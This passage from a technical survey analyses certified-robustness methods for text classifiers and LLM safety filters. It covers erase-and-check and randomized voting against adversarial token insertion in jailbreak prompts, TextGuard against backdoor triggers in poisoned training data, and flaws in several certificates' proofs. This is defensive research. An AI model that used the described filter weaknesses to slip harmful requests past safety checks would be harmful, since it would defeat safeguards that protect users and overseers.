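The bound depends only on lengths, so the program doesn't need to examine individual edited texts. For each radius, it checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to that number of edits (28 combinations for six edits). It compares the winner's lower bound with the rival's upper bound in each case and stops at the first radius where any combination fails. The printed algorithm returns this failing radius, but the accompanying text describes returning the one before it, and the results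 agree with the text. With a minimum rate of 50%, the mean radius on IMDB was 0.34, whereas the printed version would have given nearly every correctly classified review a radius of at least 1.

AdaptDel+ replaces the formula with a search. The developer sorts training texts into bins by length and, for each bin, searches for the number of surviving words that gives the largest radius at a required certified accuracy, which was 75% for most datasets. The experiments used up to 200 texts per bin and took 8 to 12 hours per dataset on one graphics processor. The deletion rate can jump from one bin to the next, so inserting a single word may change it noticeably. The knapsack bound still holds across these jumps because it requires no assumption about how the rate varies with length.

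### How much the adaptive rates gained

*AdaptDel* compares the methods on four datasets: IMDB, SpamAssassin, Yelp reviews with one to five stars, and LUN, a collection of news articles used for detecting unreliable news. As with CERT-ED, the base classifier was RoBERTa and the developers drew 1,000 copies for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate. These are the clean accuracies and mean radii:

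| Dataset | CERT-ED at 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

The paper reports an average gain of more than 50% in the mean radius, but the gain varies widely between datasets. AdaptDel improves on CERT-ED by 14% to 32%, about 23% on average. AdaptDel+ averages about 71%, but nearly all of that comes from SpamAssassin and LUN, where it more than doubles the radius. It adds 3% on Yelp, and it lowers clean accuracy on LUN by three percentage points. Yelp is difficult for every method. An undefended RoBERTa labels only 69% of the reviews correctly, and more than half of the reviews receive no certified radius.

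The gains in the number of texts covered follow the same pattern. On SpamAssassin, the median number of texts inside the certified radius rose from about 10^39 with CERT-ED to 10^73 with AdaptDel+, and on LUN from 10^38 to 10^67. On IMDB, the median fell slightly, from 10^14.5 to 10^14.0.

Most of this improvement over the 90% baseline comes from deleting more words rather than from adapting the rate. CERT-ED at a fixed rate of 95% reached a median of 10^67 texts on SpamAssassin with a clean accuracy of 97.8%, higher than AdaptDel+'s. On LUN it reached 10^61 with a clean accuracy of 96.1%. The remaining advantage of AdaptDel+ is five or six orders of magnitude, or less than one extra edit.

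AdaptDel's improvement on IMDB is smaller but easier to attribute to the adaptive rate. The mean radius rose by 22% while clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points, and most of the gain came from the longest quarter of the reviews. AdaptDel was also slightly faster than CERT-ED, at 2.9 seconds per review, because its copies of long reviews were shorter. The two methods performed about equally well in attack tests.

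### Text-CRS and the meaning of its insertion radius

Text-CRS (Zhang et al., 2023) handles insertion without deleting any words. It stores a text as a row of $n$ slots, each holding a word's vector, and fills the unused slots at the end with a padding vector. Inserting a word then takes two operations. The first replaces a padding vector with the new word's vector, and the second moves that vector into place, shifting the words after it by one slot.

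The certificate has a radius for each operation. The permutation radius limits the total number of slots the vectors move, and the embedding radius limits how much the vectors change in Euclidean distance. To get the votes, the developer randomly shuffles the slots and adds Gaussian noise to the vectors. For deletion, the developer replaces random vectors with padding instead of adding noise, and the embedding radius limits how many vectors the adversary can change.

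Huang and colleagues asked how many arbitrary insertions or deletions these radii cover. Suppose 19 of a row's 20 slots are occupied and the adversary inserts a word at the beginning. The new vector moves 19 slots forward and each of the 19 words moves one slot back, for a total movement of 38. In a row of $n$ slots, $r$ edits at the beginning can require a total movement of $2r(n-r)$ if $r$ is at most half of $n$. The permutation radius in Text-CRS is at most $n$, even for a unanimous vote, but a single edit can require $2(n-1)$, which exceeds $n$ whenever the row has more than two slots. The edit-distance radius is therefore zero for any text of more than two words, so Huang and colleagues left Text-CRS out of their experiments.

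An adversary who may insert any word can also choose one whose vector is as far as possible from the vector it replaces. For the values that Zhang and colleagues reported, that distance exceeds the embedding radius, so the certificate does not cover one arbitrary inserted word, even in a very short text.

The permutation half of this argument depends on how Text-CRS states its radius. Huang and colleagues describe the shuffle as uniformly random. If it gives every order of the whole row the same chance, then rearranging the slots beforehand has no effect on the distribution of shuffled copies or on the votes, and a permutation radius of $n$ is far too cautious. A proof that used this fact could turn the deletion certificate into a real count of deleted words, but the base classifier would have to read the words in random order. The insertion certificate would still fail because the embedding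 radius would be too small.

Text-CRS guarantees that the label holds for every edited text within both radii, which includes some insertions. If the text leaves unused slots at the end, a word inserted just before the last five words moves five slots and shifts those five words by one each, for a total of 10, which a permutation radius of 20 covers. The new word's vector must also lie close enough to the padding vector.

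## Making the voters accurate on damaged text, including large language models

The masking or deletion rate sets a ceiling on the certified radius. How close a text comes to it depends on how often the base classifier is still right when most of the words are missing. For a 50-word text with two possible labels and five words left visible in each masked copy, the masking bound allows a radius of 2 if 70% of the copies receive the right label. The radius is 3 at 80%, 4 at 90%, and 5 at 95%. A more accurate base classifier can therefore more than double the radius at the same masking rate.

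However well a voter is trained, its accuracy on damaged copies is limited by how many words in the text reveal the label. Suppose only one word in the 50-word text does, and a voter guesses between two labels when it cannot see that word. The word is missing from 90% of the copies, so the right label gets at most 55% of the votes and the developer can certify nothing. If any one of five words is enough to reveal the label, the share can reach 71% and the certified radius 2. With 20 such words, they can reach 97% and 5. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* makes a similar argument for filters that detect harmful requests. In its experiments, repeating each request five times gave the filter more evidence to find and raised the mean certified radius from 1.44 to 6.84 tokens at a masking rate of 25%.

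### What a voter may do with its copy

The masking proof relies on only one fact about the voters. If two texts differ only in words that a copy hides, they produce the same masked copy and therefore the same vote. So a voter can process its masked copy in any way, such as by refilling the gaps, correcting the grammar or sending it to a large language model, as long as it does not see the hidden words or the other copies.

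The proof in *MaskPure* assumes that the refill is deterministic, so the same masked copy always gets the same new words. The guarantee also holds if a voter chooses the words at random, as long as the probabilities depend only on the masked copy. The original and altered texts then have the same chance of each vote whenever their masked copies are identical.

The ban on seeing other copies rules out putting many copies into one prompt to save money. If each copy shows 10% of the words, 20 copies together show about 88% of them, so the model would see most of the text, including most of the adversary's changes. The Clopper–Pearson bound also requires independent votes, and votes from a shared prompt are not independent.

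The information that must be hidden from a voter depends on how the text is damaged. Under masking, the voter can receive the text's length, since substitutions don't change it. Under deletion, the voter must not receive the original length or the positions of the gaps, because an insertion changes both. A prompt that includes "this text originally had 43 words" would invalidate a deletion certificate.

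### Training, refilling and prompting

RanMASK and CERT-ED train the base classifier on damaged texts. At each training step, the developer damages the text again at random and adjusts the network to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\big],$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged copy of text $x$, and $P_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$. The proof holds for any voter, so training cannot invalidate it. The drawback is that RanMASK needs a new classifier for each dataset and masking rate.

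MaskPure repairs the damaged copies without changing the classifier. A BERT model, trained on texts from the same dataset to predict missing words, fills the gaps, and an ordinary BERT classifier labels the result. On AG News with 40% of the words hidden, this gave the same clean accuracy as RanMASK, 96.2%. With 60% hidden it reached 94.0% against RanMASK's 95.7%, and with 70% hidden it reached 93.1% against 94.5%. Part of the gap may come from RanMASK's use of RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT. MaskPure's certification results stop at 70% hidden, where the sound bound allows a radius of at most 1.

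Developers who use a large language model through a paid interface usually can't train it on masked text, but they can prompt it with the masked copies as they are. In self-denoised smoothing, which Jiabao Ji and colleagues published in 2024, the language model first fills in the gaps and then classifies the completed text. A poor guess lowers accuracy, but the certificate remains sound as long as the model sees only the masked copy when it fills in the gaps.

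Wang and colleagues tested both approaches as baselines for CluCERT. They measured clean accuracy with Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and certified radii with OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5. These are the results on AG News, alongside those for the smaller models:

| Voter | Clean accuracy | Reported radius | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on masked copies, 90% hidden | 91.1% | median 5 | 6,000 |
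| BERT with a separate refill model, 60% hidden | 94.0% | median 2 | 2 per copy |
| Large language model, masked copies as they are | 82.3% | mean 2.78 | 1,000 |
| Large language model that refills, then classifies | 84.1% | mean 3.08 | 2,000 |

Medians and means are not comparable, and the two medians are probably one word too high. All four radii also rely on the unsound shortcut of replacing β with the vote share. The last two rows can be compared with each other, and they show a small gain from refilling. Accuracy rose more on SST-2, from 84.2% to 90.4%, though the mean radius rose only from 1.24 to 1.38.

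### How many runs a radius needs

Certifying a small radius takes few copies if every copy votes the same way. For the 50-word text with five visible words, the table gives the smallest number of copies that certifies each radius in this ideal case, with a 5% chance of error. Choosing the label from a separate sample would require more copies.

| Radius | Copies needed if all agree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
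| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 19 |
| 5 | 38 |
| 6 | 237 |

Adding the last word to the radius takes more than six times as many runs as adding the one before it. If voters are right on only 80% of the copies, no number of runs can raise the radius above 3. With a fixed number of runs, a developer may therefore gain more by using a second run per copy to refill the gaps than by using twice as many copies, provided the refill makes the votes noticeably more accurate.

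### CluCERT, step by step

Wang and colleagues published CluCERT at the AAAI conference in 2026. They wanted to avoid the cost of having a language model fill every gap, and to discard copies whose meaning had drifted. The method first asks a language model to rank the words by importance and keeps only the top $L$. It makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, hides random words in each and replaces them with synonyms, mostly from WordNet. It then converts each copy into a vector that represents its meaning, groups similar copies into clusters, and counts only the votes from the largest cluster. The radius is the largest number of edits $t$ for which

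$$\underline{p}_c-\overline{p}_j>2\gamma\Delta_t$$

for every rival label $j$. Here $\underline{p}_c$ and $\overline{p}_j$ are the lower and upper bounds on the two labels' vote shares, $\Delta_t$ is the masking bound for $t$ changed words, and $\gamma$ is the factor for how reliably the refill restores the meaning.

Wang and colleagues certified ChatGPT-3.5 on three datasets. GSM8K contains mathematical word problems, for which the "label" is the numerical answer. They shortened the texts for every method, and these are the mean radii:

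| Treatment of hidden words | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left masked | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Refilled by a language model | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| Refilled with synonyms | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| Refilled with synonyms, largest cluster only | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Generating 1,000 copies was also about 6.8 times faster than with language-model refills. The radii are useful only if the masking bound still holds, and each step of CluCERT weakens that bound.

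**Synonym refills.** Replacing a hidden word with a synonym requires knowing the word, although Wang and colleagues' notation makes the refill a function of the masked text, which would satisfy the rule. Suppose a 50-word review has one non-neutral word, "love", which the adversary changes to "hate". The copies that hide this word contain "adore" if they come from the original and "detest" if they come from the edited text. The edit therefore changes every copy, and a unanimous positive vote can become a unanimous negative one. With five words visible and 1,000 copies, CluCERT's formula would give the original a radius of 6, but its true radius is 0.

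A valid bound has to count how often the two words receive the same refill. If each hidden word gets a random synonym from a set of fixed size, and $o_1,\dots,o_d$ are the overlaps between the synonym sets of the original words and their replacements, as in SAFER, no vote share can move by more than

$$1-(1-\Delta_d)\prod_{j=1}^{d}o_j.$$

For two changes with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.8, the 50-word text needs a vote share above 91.8%, compared with 69.2% when the words are really hidden. If the adversary may use any word, the overlap can be zero, in which case the bound certifies nothing.

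Wang and colleagues argue that copies keeping the original meaning form one large cluster, while distorted ones scatter. They conclude in Theorem 2 that clustering increases the certified radius, but they assume that it raises the winner's vote share and lowers every rival's. Their proof also rounds the gain down to a whole number, which can be zero.

The larger problem is that the bound limits changes in the vote across all copies, not within the cluster that is kept. Suppose 520 of 1,000 copies are in one cluster and all vote positive, and the other 480 are in a second cluster and all vote negative. Discarding the smaller cluster leaves a unanimous positive vote. If one changed word appears in 100 copies and moves them from the first cluster to the second, the clusters become 420 and 580, and the vote becomes unanimously negative. CluCERT's experiments also drop copies that are not similar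 enough to the original text, so the filter uses the hidden words directly.

A sound filter would evaluate each masked copy separately. If a copy looks incoherent, the voter can return "no vote", but the developer still counts that copy in the total. These abstentions can lower a rival label's share but cannot make a narrow win unanimous.

**Shortening the text.** The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but changing one word of the original can alter the ranking and so replace one kept word with another. Every kept word between the dropped word and its replacement then moves by one position, and a single edit to the original can become many edits to the shortened text. A developer could avoid this by shortening each copy after masking, so that the hidden words cannot affect the ranking.

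The proof defines the factor $\gamma$ as the highest probability, over all permitted edits and all copies that show a changed word, that the edit changes the prediction. It also assumes a deterministic refill. If the classifier is deterministic too, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, so $\gamma$ is 1 if any edit changes any such copy's prediction, and it then has no effect on the bound. In practice, Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the winner's vote share, assuming that a copy's vote doesn't depend on whether it shows a changed word. RanMASK uses the same shortcut for β, with the same flaw.

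The flaw is worse with many possible labels, because a rival can take votes from other labels as well as from the winner. Wang and colleagues argue that only the winner's loss matters, but that is true only with two labels, where the rival gains exactly what the winner loses. On a mathematics problem, the wrong answers may be so scattered that each gets less than 1% of the votes. If the correct answer has 20% and each copy shows 40% of the words, the formula compares a margin of at least 0.19 with 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 and certifies a radius of 1. Yet changing one number in the problem could affect 40% of the copies, all of which might then agree on a different answer.

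A single edit can change the correct answer to a GSM8K problem, for example replacing "3 apples" with "5 apples", just as deleting "not" can reverse the sentiment of a film review. A good solver should therefore have a radius of 0 on nearly every problem, so a mean radius of 1.16 suggests that some certificates are false.

On AG News, CluCERT gained 0.43 words over language-model refills, about 0.30 from the synonym refills and the other 0.13 from the clustering. Neither step has a valid proof.

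### Erase-and-check

Unlike attackers of a sentiment classifier, attackers of a filter for harmful requests want only one kind of mistake. They try to make harmful requests look harmless and have little reason to do the opposite. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, use this asymmetry to certify against inserted tokens without a majority vote. Their method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the received prompt and on versions of it with up to $d$ tokens removed, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

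If an attacker inserts at most $d$ tokens into a harmful prompt $P$, one of the versions has exactly those tokens removed and is therefore $P$ itself. If the filter flags $P$, the method flags the edited prompt, whatever the attacker inserted.

Certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on the unedited prompts, for any $d$. Kumar and colleagues built one filter by prompting Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023, to judge whether a request was harmful. This filter flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. They also trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, as a second filter, and it flagged all 120 of its test prompts.

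The number of versions depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. The table counts them for $d=6$, including the unchanged prompt:

| Where tokens may be inserted | 20-token prompt | 100-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 | 586 |
| Anywhere, separately | 60,460 | about 1.27 billion |

When tokens could be inserted anywhere, DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds per safe prompt at $d=2$ and 28 seconds at $d=6$. Llama 2 was much slower, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to $d=3$. They also tried checking only a random sample of the versions, which is faster but loses the guarantee.

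Every extra version the filter checks is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged each version independently with a probability of 0.1%, checking 21 versions would flag about 2% of harmless prompts. Checking 1,811 versions, the number for one block of up to 20 tokens in a 100-token prompt, would flag about 84%. Versions of the same prompt are similar, so mistakes tend to occur together and fewer harmless prompts are flagged than these figures suggest. With Llama 2, erase-and-check correctly passed 97% of safe prompts when it removed up to 20 tokens from the end, but accuracy fell faster for blocks inserted anywhere.

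The DistilBERT filter passed 98.3% of safe prompts when the method removed blocks of up to 30 tokens. Kumar and colleagues had trained it to treat shortened safe prompts as safe. The test set had only 120 safe prompts, all written by ChatGPT, and the filter wrongly flagged two of them. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%.

Better training cannot remove every false positive, because the guarantee itself requires some. Erasing "not" from "how not to start a house fire" leaves "how to start a house fire". If the filter flags the shorter request, erase-and-check must also flag the longer one, because an attacker could have produced it by inserting "not".

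The certificate does not cover substitutions or deletions by the attacker, because removing tokens cannot restore the original words. It can, however, cover many more insertions than a majority vote can. To certify 20 insertions with the deletion method from the previous section, the developer would need a deletion rate above 96.6%, which leaves about one token in 30, too few for most filters to recognise a short request.

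### Voting with a large language model as a safety filter

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* also uses this asymmetry, but keeps the vote. Its filters are language models instructed to judge whether a request is harmful. The developer makes copies of the request in which each token has a 10% chance of being hidden or randomly replaced, and flags the request if the filter flags more than 0.0046% of the copies, instead of more than half.

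The low threshold makes certification possible even though each copy shows 90% of the text. With masking, changing $d$ tokens can lower the flagged share by at most $1-0.1^d$. A majority vote could not certify a request against even one change. With the lower threshold, a request has a certified radius of 2 if slightly more than 99% of its copies are flagged, and the largest possible radius is 4.

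On 50 harmful requests, the mean radius for GPT-4o was 2.00 with masking and 2.02 with random replacement. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, it was 1.82 and 1.54. Random replacement gives a slightly better bound than masking at the same vote share, but the replacement words may confuse a weaker model more than gaps do. The researchers' own annotation suggests that changing about three tokens, on average, removes a request's harmful meaning, so a radius much above 2 would force the filter to flag harmless text.

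Each of these radii took 1,000,000 model runs to compute, and cutting the number to 10,000 lowered the mean radius from 1.64 to 1.39 across a subset of the experiments. Ordinary use would also take many runs. If a request's flagged share is exactly at the threshold, a developer needs about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one flag. The researchers chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts, but they warn that this doesn't independently estimate the false-positive rate. Raising the threshold to 10% reduced the mean radius to zero.

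The paper also reports a mean radius of 6.41 for Llama-3-8B when the developer adds padding to the end of each request. That figure counts substitutions within the padded region, and none of the paper's certificates cover insertion or deletion. The certificates also cover only the filter, not the answers of the language model behind it.

In the paper's attack tests on three open models, the deterministic defences kept at most 2% of responses safe, while the randomized ones kept 62% to 88% safe. The researchers regard the randomized defences' figures as a loose upper bound, because randomness can hinder an attack's search without removing the weakness.

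### A certificate with a missing half

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (February 2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, return to the majority vote and train the language model for it. The model classifies many copies of the input as safe or harmful, and the majority decides. Every copy keeps the fixed parts of the input, such as the system's instructions, and a random selection of the user's tokens. The method is intended to guarantee that changing up to $R$ of the user's tokens cannot alter the decision.

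The developer stops the model from attending to the hidden tokens instead of replacing them with a placeholder, so the visible tokens keep their positions. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmful requests with randomly varying shares of the tokens visible. They also save computation by processing fixed text once and reusing the result. This is safe only for text before the user's message. Text after the message must be processed again for each copy, because its stored result could carry information about hidden tokens.

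Let $\rho$ be the share of copies that hide all $R$ changed tokens. The proof shows that the winner keeps its lead if its margin exceeds $2-2\rho$, but the theorem and the algorithm that computes the radii require only a margin above $1-2\rho$. With two labels, this weaker condition guarantees the winner some votes but not necessarily a majority. That would be enough for a filter that flags a request whenever any copy is flagged, but Cheng and colleagues use a majority vote.

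A margin can never exceed 1, so the proof requires $\rho$ to be above one half. The table compares the reported median radii with the largest radius that the proof allows for a long message, together with the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Tokens visible | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
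| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend showing 70% of the tokens, a rate at which the proof certifies no edits. Even under the weaker condition, a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies with an error probability of 0.1% could certify at most 7 edits at that rate, but they report a median of 8 and, in a separate comparison, means above 14. That comparison also gives the accuracy on harmless questions at the 70% rate as 94.1% instead of 67.9%.

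The threat model includes insertions and deletions, but the proof compares two texts position by position and covers only substitutions. A valid version would need to hide most of the user's message. The largest radius, 6, is reached with 10% of the message visible, where MMLU accuracy is 34.2%, about half the accuracy with 90% visible. Computing all the certificates took about 450 hours on GPUs.

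## Voting over fixed, separate groups of words

Certifying a text with CERT-ED takes 5,000 runs of the base classifier, and the certificate still has a 5% chance of being wrong. A developer can avoid sampling by using a fixed rule to split the text into separate groups of words. The usual rule uses a hash function such as MD5, which converts any string into a large number that looks random but is always the same for that string. The developer divides each word's hash by the number of groups $m$ and uses the remainder as the word's group number. The base classifier labels each group separately, and the label with the most votes wins. With 21 groups, the developer counts all 21 votes, so the certificate has no error probability if the base classifier always gives the same answer to the same words.

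A word's group number must depend only on the word itself. If it also depended on the length of the text or on the neighbouring words, one edit could move many other words to new groups.

### Counting the votes an edit can change

Suppose the adversary's edits change the contents of at most $k$ groups. At worst, $k$ votes for the winner $y$ become votes for a single rival $c$. The developer also needs a fixed rule for ties, because breaking them at random would bring chance back into the result. The usual rule numbers the labels and gives every tie to the lower number. If $N_c$ is the number of groups that vote for label $c$, the winner keeps its place when

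$$N_y-k\ge N_c+k+\mathbb{1}[c<y]\quad\text{for every } c\ne y,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c<y]$ is 1 if $c$ wins ties against $y$ and 0 otherwise. The largest number of changed groups that the prediction is certain to survive is therefore

$$k=\left\lfloor\frac{N_y-\max_{c\ne y}\left(N_c+\mathbb{1}[c<y]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

If 21 groups vote 16 to 5, changing five groups can at worst make the vote 11 to 10, and changing a sixth can reverse it. An even margin can end in a tie. With 20 groups voting 15 to 5, changing five can make the vote 10 to 10, so $k$ is 5 if the winner has the lower class number and 4 if it has the higher one. A group that receives no words casts no vote. An inserted word can give it one, but that narrows the margin by only one vote, so the formula still holds.

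An inserted or deleted word changes one group, so the 16–5 vote survives five insertions or five deletions. A substitution can change two groups, because it removes a word from one and usually adds its replacement to another. Two substitutions change at most four groups, but three can change six, so the developer can certify only two substitutions. Every copy of an inserted word lands in the same group, so the guarantee covers five different inserted words, each repeated any number of times.

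Position gives the opposite result. If the developer deals the words out to the 21 groups in the order they appear, a substitution changes only one group, but an insertion at the beginning can change them all. For a vote of 16 to 5, the two rules certify:

| Edit | Groups changed, by hash | Edits certified | Groups changed, by position | Edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | 1 | 5 | up to 21 | 0 |
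| Delete a word | 1 | 5 | up to 21 | 0 |
| Substitute a word | up to 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Random deletion certifies more edits than hash groups do at the same vote share. If each copy keeps each word with probability 1/21, it contains as much text on average as one of the 21 groups. When 16/21 of 4,000 such copies vote for the winner, CERT-ED's bound certifies five substitutions or eight insertions. An inserted word appears in a random selection of the copies, including some that already voted against the winner. With hash groups, an adversary who knows the hash function can choose words that land only in groups that voted for the winner. The vote-count certificate already assumes this, so the developer doesn't need to keep the hash function secret. It also assumes that any change to a group flips its vote, so a proof that some groups can withstand an edit would increase the certified radius.

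### Data whose positions stay fixed

Grouping by position works well when nothing can be inserted. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divided the pixels of an image or the columns of a table into separate sets and trained one model on each set. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, this method certified robustness to a median of 13 changed pixels, compared with 10 for randomized ablation, the image method that RanMASK adapts. It took about 7 milliseconds per certificate, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomized ablation, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 62.4% compared with 64.7%.

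Part of the gain came from a second vote, in which Hammoudeh and Lowd had every model choose between the two leading labels. This raised the median from 11 pixels to 13, because models that had chosen neither label in the first vote could now help widen the gap between them. A developer could add the same second vote for word groups when there are more than two labels, such as news topics.

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, cut a program into chunks of consecutive bytes, classify each chunk separately and take a vote. They first pad each section of the program to a whole number of chunks, so inserted content fills its own chunks and leaves the others intact. Insertions can then add votes for the wrong label but can't remove votes for the right one, so a margin equal to the number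 of inserted chunks is enough to guarantee the prediction. An attacker who overwrites existing bytes can also remove votes for the right label, so the required margin doubles.

Text has no such sections, but its sentences could serve as groups. Suppose a full stop always ends a sentence and each sentence casts one vote. Inserting a word then changes only one sentence. Inserting a full stop splits a sentence, which can replace one vote for the winner with two for a rival and narrow the margin by three. Deleting a full stop can also narrow it by three, so a 16–5 vote would survive any three word edits. Each sentence would keep its word order, but many sentences in a review contain no opinion, and short texts have too few sentences for a vote.

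### From poisoned training data to TextGuard

The vote count comes from work on data poisoning, where an adversary tampers with training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to a part of the dataset by its hash, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. Adding or removing an example changes one model, and altering an example counts as one removal and one addition. The method certified at least half of the test images against nine added or removed training images on CIFAR-10, and against over 500 on MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits.

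This method, often called partition aggregation, does not protect against edits to the text being classified, because every model reads the whole text. This limits its guarantee against backdoor attacks, in which the adversary plants a trigger in the training data and later adds it to the texts it wants misclassified. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee holds only if adding the trigger to a text would not fool models trained without the poisoned data.

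Partition aggregation also works poorly when an attacker poisons as many examples as backdoor attacks usually do. HSOL, a dataset of short texts labelled toxic or normal, has 5,823 training texts, so poisoning 1% of them affects 58. These could all land in different parts, so the vote would need at least 117 models to keep a clean majority, with each trained on about 50 texts. In *TextGuard*, Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested partition aggregation with 200 models and certified only 12.4% of the HSOL texts.

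TextGuard divides the words into groups instead of dividing the training examples. Pei and colleagues assign each word to a group by its MD5 hash, in both training and test texts. They sort the words in each group by their IDs in BERT's vocabulary, so a trigger that relies on word order has no effect. They train one BERT model for each group, giving every fragment the label of its full text. A trigger word always falls in the same group, so it can corrupt only one model, however many training texts contain it. Three models can tolerate one corrupted vote only if all three agree. With three groups, a one-word trigger and 1% of the training texts poisoned, TextGuard certified 62.3% of the HSOL texts. With 10% poisoned, it certified 60.1% on HSOL, 75.0% on AG News and 36.2% on SST-2.

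More groups tolerate longer triggers. These are the certified accuracies on HSOL with seven groups, for an attack that leaves the training labels correct:

| Different trigger words | Each text certified separately | All texts certified together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 61.4% | 64.2% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 15.3% |

The higher figures come from a joint calculation over the whole test set. The attacker uses the same trigger in every text, so the same groups are corrupt each time. Pei and colleagues try every combination of corrupt groups and report the lowest accuracy.

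### What carries over to edits at test time

An adversary who inserts words into a text only at test time still changes at most one group per different word, so the same vote count gives a certificate. The figures for texts certified separately also apply here, because they come from models trained on clean data. The seven-group classifier certifies 33.3% of the texts against two different inserted words and, because a substitution can change two groups, 33.3% against one substitution. It can never certify two substitutions, because four changed groups out of seven are a majority. Each deletion, which Pei and colleagues do not consider, changes at most one group. The certificate also holds if the adversary rearranges the whole text, because sorting removes the original order.

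The joint calculation does not carry over, because an adversary can pick different words for each text. The figures also cover only normal texts, because the attacker in these experiments wants normal texts classified as toxic. Someone evading a content filter wants toxic texts classified as normal, and Pei and colleagues report no certified accuracy for this attack.

If the only concern is test-time edits, one base classifier can read all the groups and learn from all the fragments, so there is no need for a separate model for each group. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) does this for point clouds, the sets of points in space that laser scanners produce. It assigns each of 10,000 points to one of 400 groups by hashing the point's coordinates. Its certified accuracy was 79% on ModelNet40, a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, against any mixture of 50 added, deleted or modified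 points. The certified accuracy of two methods based on random copies was 0% at that size. Splitting a point cloud loses less information than splitting a sentence, because points have no order.

No method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to certify test-time word edits with fixed word groups. Recent text certificates such as Wang and colleagues' CluCERT still rely on random copies. So does *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), which covers inputs that pair a text with other data. Methods that use hash groups have developed further in other fields. *AGNNCert* (2025) and *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) use them for networks that classify graphs.

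Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend partition aggregation to models that write text, but only against poisoned training data. They also describe a 2024 defence by Xiang and colleagues for language models that look up documents before answering. The model answers from each document separately, and the defence combines the answers. This is a vote over fixed groups of text at test time, but each group is a whole document, and the guarantee concerns corrupted documents, not edited words.

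### What a fragment loses

Pei and colleagues give the example "not a bad journey at all", a positive sentence from SST-2. With seven groups, "not" and "bad" have a one-in-seven chance of being in the same group, and even then sorting may put them in the wrong order. A classifier that ignored word order labelled the sentence negative and had 80.7% accuracy on SST-2, while TextGuard labelled it positive and had 89.3% accuracy. Pei and colleagues conclude that TextGuard captures relations between words, but the 89.3% comes from a variant that has no robustness proof and in which every model reads the whole test text.

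Clean accuracy on HSOL fell from about 91% to about 81% when the models read only their own groups of words, without the word order, instead of whole texts.

The loss grows with the number of groups. With 21 groups, a unanimous vote certifies only five substitutions, and each group has only about 11 words of a 230-word review. A typical AG News text would leave fewer than two words per group, and an average SST-2 sentence of 19 words would leave about 40% of the groups empty. Hashing also sends every "the" to the same group, so the groups can be uneven. Zhang and colleagues found that a hash function with more even groups gave higher certified accuracy on point clouds.

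A second model can fill in the missing words, as MaskPure does for masked copies, provided it sees only one group at a time. Zhang and colleagues tried this approach on point clouds, using a network that completes partial ones. It gave higher certified accuracy than running an ordinary classifier on the fragments, but lower accuracy than training the classifier on fragments from the start.

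## Certifying several trained models together

Splitting a text's words into groups limits the adversary because each edit reaches only one or two voters. If a developer instead trains several models that each read the whole text, one edit can reach every model but may not fool them all. Most work on joint certificates for such models concerns images or poisoned training data. The arguments mostly apply to text too, since they depend on how many models an edit can reach.

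### Unanimity, majority and averaging

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) compares three ways of combining models. Under unanimity, the ensemble returns a label only if every member predicts it. Under majority, it returns a label that more than half of the members predict. Both rules reject the input if no label has enough votes. Under averaging, the ensemble averages the members' scores for each label and returns the label with the highest average, so it always gives an answer.

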